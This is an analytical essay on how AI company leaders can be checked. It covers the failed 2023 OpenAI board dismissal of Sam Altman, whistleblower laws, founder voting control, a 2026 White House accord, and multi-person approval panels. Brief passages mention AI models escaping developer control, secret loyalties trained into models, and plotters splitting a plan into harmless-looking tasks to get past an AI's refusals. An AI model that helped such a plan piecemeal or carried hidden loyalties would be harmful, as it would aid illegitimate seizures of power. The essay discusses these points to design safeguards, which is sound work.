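Vetting comes too late for leaders already in place, but others can still report their conduct, dismiss them or limit what they can do alone. Directors who share what they know may agree to dismiss a chief executive, but they still have to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, and later court testimony has made this the best documented attempt in the industry.

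### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI, and most of its members held no shares in the company. On 17 November the board announced that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would leave. In the statement published by OpenAI (2023), the directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work, but they gave no examples.

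Much of the case against Altman came from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. One or more of the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked him for a memo, and he wrote them 52 pages. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

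Support for the decision collapsed within days. Greg Brockman, who had lost the chairmanship, resigned as president. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she pressed for Altman's return. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

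The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. After reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. They found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. In their view, the directors had acted within their powers, but had rushed, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to answer. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

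Altman said at the time that he could have handled a dispute with one director "with more grace and care". Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes a joint statement by Toner and McCauley that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

More came out in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, went to trial. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026), Toner testified that the board had acted because of "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's complaint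 that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

Altman rejected this picture of him, telling the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Altman also said there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the lawsuit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not decide who was right about the events of 2023.

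### What the directors lacked

This case shows that the legal power to dismiss a leader may achieve little on its own, though it doesn't settle what sort of person Altman is.

The directors' evidence was largely second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he testified that it had not occurred to him to check her account with the other executives it mentioned. One passage in the memo concerned the internal board that reviewed new models for safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati later testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. The directors could have asked the lawyer concerned. Sutskever now thinks second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

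Checking would have meant telling more people, any of whom might have warned Altman. A board could ease this problem by having a law firm ready that reports only to the independent directors. It could also put a chief executive on paid leave while the firm investigates, much as American nuclear sites suspend people's access without first deciding that they are at fault.

At Uber in 2017, an investigation came before investors moved to oust the chief executive. After an engineer publicly described sexual harassment at the company, outside lawyers examined its culture, and the board adopted their recommendations. A week later, five large investors demanded that Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive, resign. He agreed, saying that he wanted Uber to get back to building instead of being distracted by another fight. The lawyers' work gave the investors reasons they could defend in public.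 But the order of events may not explain the whole difference in outcome between Uber and OpenAI, because Uber's investors wanted the chief executive gone, while OpenAI's largest investor wanted stability.

OpenAI's directors also had no votes to spare. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a dismissal needed five votes. Three members then left. Of the remaining six, Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted against, so all four others had to agree. Sutskever testified that he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. When he changed his mind days after the dismissal, there was no longer a majority for it. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

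The directors also had not prepared the people they depended on. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. Employees had received almost no explanation for it, and they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 people who might join a new board, though he denied demanding Altman's return.

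The directors also had no successor with a following. They briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever recalls that the other directors supported this more than he did, but Toner has publicly disputed that, according to Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever also recalls that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. That position was defensible for a charity's director, but it gave employees no reason to stay.

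A failed dismissal can leave a company worse off than no attempt, because the directors who were willing to object lose their seats. Let *B* be the benefit of a removal that lasts, *F* the damage from one that fails, and *p* the chance that it lasts. Trying is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which means that *p* must exceed *F* / (*B* + *F*). If *B* and *F* are equal, the directors need better than even odds. If failure would do a third as much damage as success would do good, they need only 25 per cent. A month spent collecting signed statements and finding a successor can be worth the delay if it raises *p* enough, but not if the leader is about to do something irreversible.

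Needing employees' support to remove a leader protects a good one from a hasty board. But employees might support a charming and ruthless leader just as strongly, especially if their savings depend on the company.

### What employees can report

Directors see little firsthand, so they depend on staff who are willing to tell them what is happening. The law protects some of them from retaliation, but the main rules differ in which staff they cover and which reports they protect.

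| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | Must the conduct be illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No, if the danger is serious enough |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Yes, but it need not be a crime |
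| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff, shareholders and directors | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | It must break the rules or defeat their purpose |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No |

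SB 53 is the most relevant of these to the large American developers. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with biological or similar weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes its developer's control. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to serve only himself, that would not obviously fit this list, because the model would be under his control. An employee who discovered the plan might have to argue that it broke some other rule.

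The act covers much conduct that isn't a crime. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose the framework requires an internal safety board to review every major model, and the chief executive lies so that one model can skip the review. The act would protect an employee in a safety role who reported this as a breach, for which the state can fine the company up to $1 million. It would not protect her for reporting that he humiliates his assistants or tells two executives opposite stories, though these may be the earliest signs of malevolence.

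SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also inform its officers and directors of reports at least every quarter, but need not tell any officer or director whom a report accuses. This partly solves the problem that worried Sutskever, though three months is a long time if a leader is about to take control of a model. The act protects reports to managers with the right authority, California's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists.

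Europe's rules cover more people. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and usually respond within three months. Workers can also go directly to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own reporting tool. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A whistleblower's motives don't matter, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. This is sensible because a resentful employee can be right, but investigators still have to check every claim, since a manipulative employee can use the channel against a rival.

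The European rules may not help an engineer in San Francisco much. She could send a report to Brussels about a model sold in Europe, but a European court would struggle to get her job back if she were fired for it. The federal bill would help her more, by letting her take a complaint to the Labor Department and then to a jury, even if her employment contract required private arbitration. She could also report a danger that broke no law, if the company had failed to respond to it properly.

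Ordinary company law may also help. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026. American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If a leader falsely told investors that the company had completed safety tests, an employee could report that as possible fraud, whether or not the model was dangerous. The protection covers staff with no safety role, but it depends on harm to investors.

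### Agreements not to criticise

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless they have promised not to. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the clause and released most former employees from the agreements. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

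These changes let former employees give opinions, but not publish internal documents. Confidentiality agreements still protect trade secrets. Federal law allows people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or the government to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not allow such disclosures to report conduct that is cruel but legal.

Former employees may also stay quiet for financial reasons, even if they never signed a promise to do so. If a private company decides who may sell its shares and when, they may worry that it will stop them from selling if they offend it. A stock market listing reduces this worry, because people can eventually sell to anyone. New directors should ask to see every type of exit agreement the company uses, and ask a few former employees whether they felt free to talk. In 2024 OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.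 Such a hotline is much more useful if its reports go directly to directors whose seats do not depend on the person under suspicion.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, so the practical question is who can replace the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What a board would face if it dismissed the leader |
|---|---|---|
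| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Largely the same people sit on both boards |
| Anthropic | An independent trust chooses a majority, and the founders have the most votes for the rest | The trust could replace a majority of the board |
| Google | The shareholders of its parent, Alphabet | Two founders hold just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Its shareholders | The chief executive holds about 61 per cent of the votes |
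| xAI | The shareholders of SpaceX, which now owns it | The chief executive holds most of the votes |

Founders can keep control with surprisingly few shares. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all shares and holds all the special ones, his share of the votes is

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

He has a majority of the votes once he holds more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9 per cent. With 13.5 per cent of the shares, he has about 61 per cent of the votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. A board could still vote to dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him. Criticism from employees and investors might restrain him.

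Anthropic has a more elaborate arrangement, in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or appoint others. His sister Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Because the trust controls the board, a stock exchange rule lets Anthropic do without a fully independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei also sits on that committee.

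For most other shareholder decisions, Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a joint company, in which each has one vote. If the joint company decides by simple majority, four founders can direct the whole block. Unlike Zuckerberg, the chief executive can't direct it alone, though the seven are old colleagues and two are siblings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could protect the company against a bad leader, but not if the other founders and the staff support that leader. OpenAI's board faced that kind of support for its chief executive in 2023.

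Some of these protections can also shield a dangerous leader. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will face election each year. Staggered terms hinder hostile takeovers, but they would also slow down shareholders who wanted to replace directors loyal to a dangerous leader.

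OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the business, and the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. But the two boards share members, so the Foundation is only partly independent of the company it oversees. Its oversight would be stronger if several Foundation directors were required to have no seat on the company's board, choose their own advisers and hear directly from staff.

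### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the subject. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

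A board committee can do little to constrain a chief executive who can replace its members. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, which had two members when the company filed its prospectus in October, and OpenAI has the Foundation's committee. The accord may therefore change more at companies that had no such committee, but a committee has the least independence at those with a controlling founder.

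An outside auditor's value depends on who hires it and what it may see. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before its collapse in 2001. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it had a lot to lose by objecting. American law now requires an independent committee of directors to hire a listed company's financial auditor, and bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. AI companies could adopt the same rules. They could also require the auditor to report certain findings to a regulator, because a committee that answers to the founder might conceal them.

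Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. That person might restrain a reckless company, but would be poorly placed to stop a president who wanted to misuse the companies' AI. Congress, courts or another country's regulators would have to do that.

### Limits that apply to any leader

All of these bodies have to judge leaders. Some people would rather limit the powers of the office, so that it matters less who holds it. Altman took this view in court in 2026, testifying that OpenAI's founders had not wanted one person to control artificial general intelligence, however good that person's intentions. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he warned again in September 2026 about power concentrating in a single person or company.

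The argument for limits on leaders is strong because nobody has to identify the malevolent ones first. Honest leaders can also accept limits more easily than a personality test, since limits involve no accusation.

A rule could require at least three members of a five-person panel to approve any copying of a model's weights, change to its core objectives or use of a version without safeguards. If each member independently had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving an improper request, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 6 per cent. The panel would take some time and need members who understand what they are approving, but few actions are dangerous enough to require its approval.

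Auditors can check whether the company follows such a rule by, for example, comparing a digital fingerprint of the model they tested with one of the model in use. If anyone has changed even one of the model's numbers, the fingerprints will differ. Matching fingerprints don't rule out a secret loyalty that was already in the tested model, so auditors would also need to examine how the company trained it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could give those evaluators a better view than an annual visit.

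The AI could also refuse to help. Anthropic instructs its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to assist illegitimate seizures of power, even at Anthropic's request. But the constitution covers only general-access models, so a specialised model might not refuse.

It is also hard to specify when an AI should refuse. A general may describe a coup as the defence of the constitution, and a lawful government may have to act fast against a real coup. Officials will look for another model if the AI refuses too readily, but if it takes every request at face value, a plotter will split the plan into harmless-looking tasks. Outside testers could try both false justifications and split-up plans, including in requests that appear to come from the chief executive, and publish how often the model complies. The results would apply only to the tested version, so the company would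 also need a rule against using untested versions for sensitive work.

### When a leader dismantles the limits

The main objection to this view is that a malevolent leader will try to weaken the limits. On the five-person panel above, the chance that an improper request succeeds is about 6 per cent. If the leader replaces one member with a loyalist who approves everything, it rises to 18 per cent. With two loyalists it is 49 per cent, and with three, success is certain. If all five members had to agree, the chance with two loyalists would be only 0.8 per cent. But any member could then block a necessary decision, which would give a spiteful member a good deal of power.

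Stalin gained power largely by appointing supporters to posts throughout the Communist Party, which he could do after becoming its general secretary in 1922. Many colleagues had thought the job was administrative. In January 1923 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a note calling Stalin too rude and suggesting that the party find a way to remove him from the post. When party leaders discussed the note after Lenin's death in 1924, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who feared Leon Trotsky more, helped Stalin stay on as general secretary, and he had both of them shot in 1936.

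Those who could have removed Stalin in 1924 had a written warning from Lenin, whom they respected most. But they did not agree that Stalin was the greatest danger, and each year he had more supporters in the bodies that could have removed him. This suggests that a dangerous leader should be removed early, even though evidence is usually thinnest then. It also suggests that leaders should be barred from the start from appointing the people who supervise them, because such a rule requires no evidence against anyone.

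Richard Nixon was much less successful against the limits on his office. In October 1973 he ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating him over the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than carry out the order, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his tapes, and he resigned in August 1974. The limits survived both because he did not control Congress or the courts and because some of his officials were willing to lose their jobs.

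### Choosing the people who enforce the limits

Selecting leaders carefully and limiting their power therefore depend on each other more than supporters of either approach sometimes admit. Limits reduce the harm a bad leader can do, which also weakens the case for a strict personality test. In the earlier example, screening was worthwhile if the average harm from a bad appointment was more than 4.6 times the loss from rejecting a good candidate. If a panel prevented nine-tenths of that harm, screening would be worthwhile only if the harm without the panel was more than 46 times that loss. A company could then choose its chief executive mainly for competence and record, and spend more effort on vetting the panel.

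This division of labour is practical partly because trustees, auditors and panel members are easier to replace than a founder, and no customers or investors depend on them personally. They can serve fixed terms and be appointed by different institutions. A board can also reject a candidate for the panel over modest doubts that would not justify dismissing a successful chief executive. Technical staff who maintain an AI's refusals should be chosen with similar care, since one of them could secretly remove those refusals.

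The two approaches can also multiply each other's effect. In the earlier figures, 7.5 per cent of candidates for top posts have worrying traits, and screening reduces this to 2.6 per cent. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with these traits makes one improper request.

| | Panel with two loyalists | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Screening | 1.3% | 0.15% |

The percentages are the chance that the new leader has the traits and gets the request approved. With these numbers, an independent panel lowers that chance more than screening does, and using both lowers it most. The real benefit would be smaller, because a person who can fool a test is probably also good at winning over a panel. Sutskever similarly said in his deposition that whoever controls artificial general intelligence will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing such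 a person will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to gain that control.

Violations of these limits can also provide the kind of evidence that OpenAI's directors lacked. A chief executive who hides requests from the panel, pushes out members who refuse or keeps an unrecorded copy of a model leaves documents and witnesses. An honest executive who thinks an approval rule is too slow has no need to do any of this, because they can ask the board to change it. Directors could agree in advance that any such violation leads to an outside investigation and, if the investigators confirm it, to dismissal. Employees and investors would then know the grounds for dismissal before anyone had a reason to take sides.
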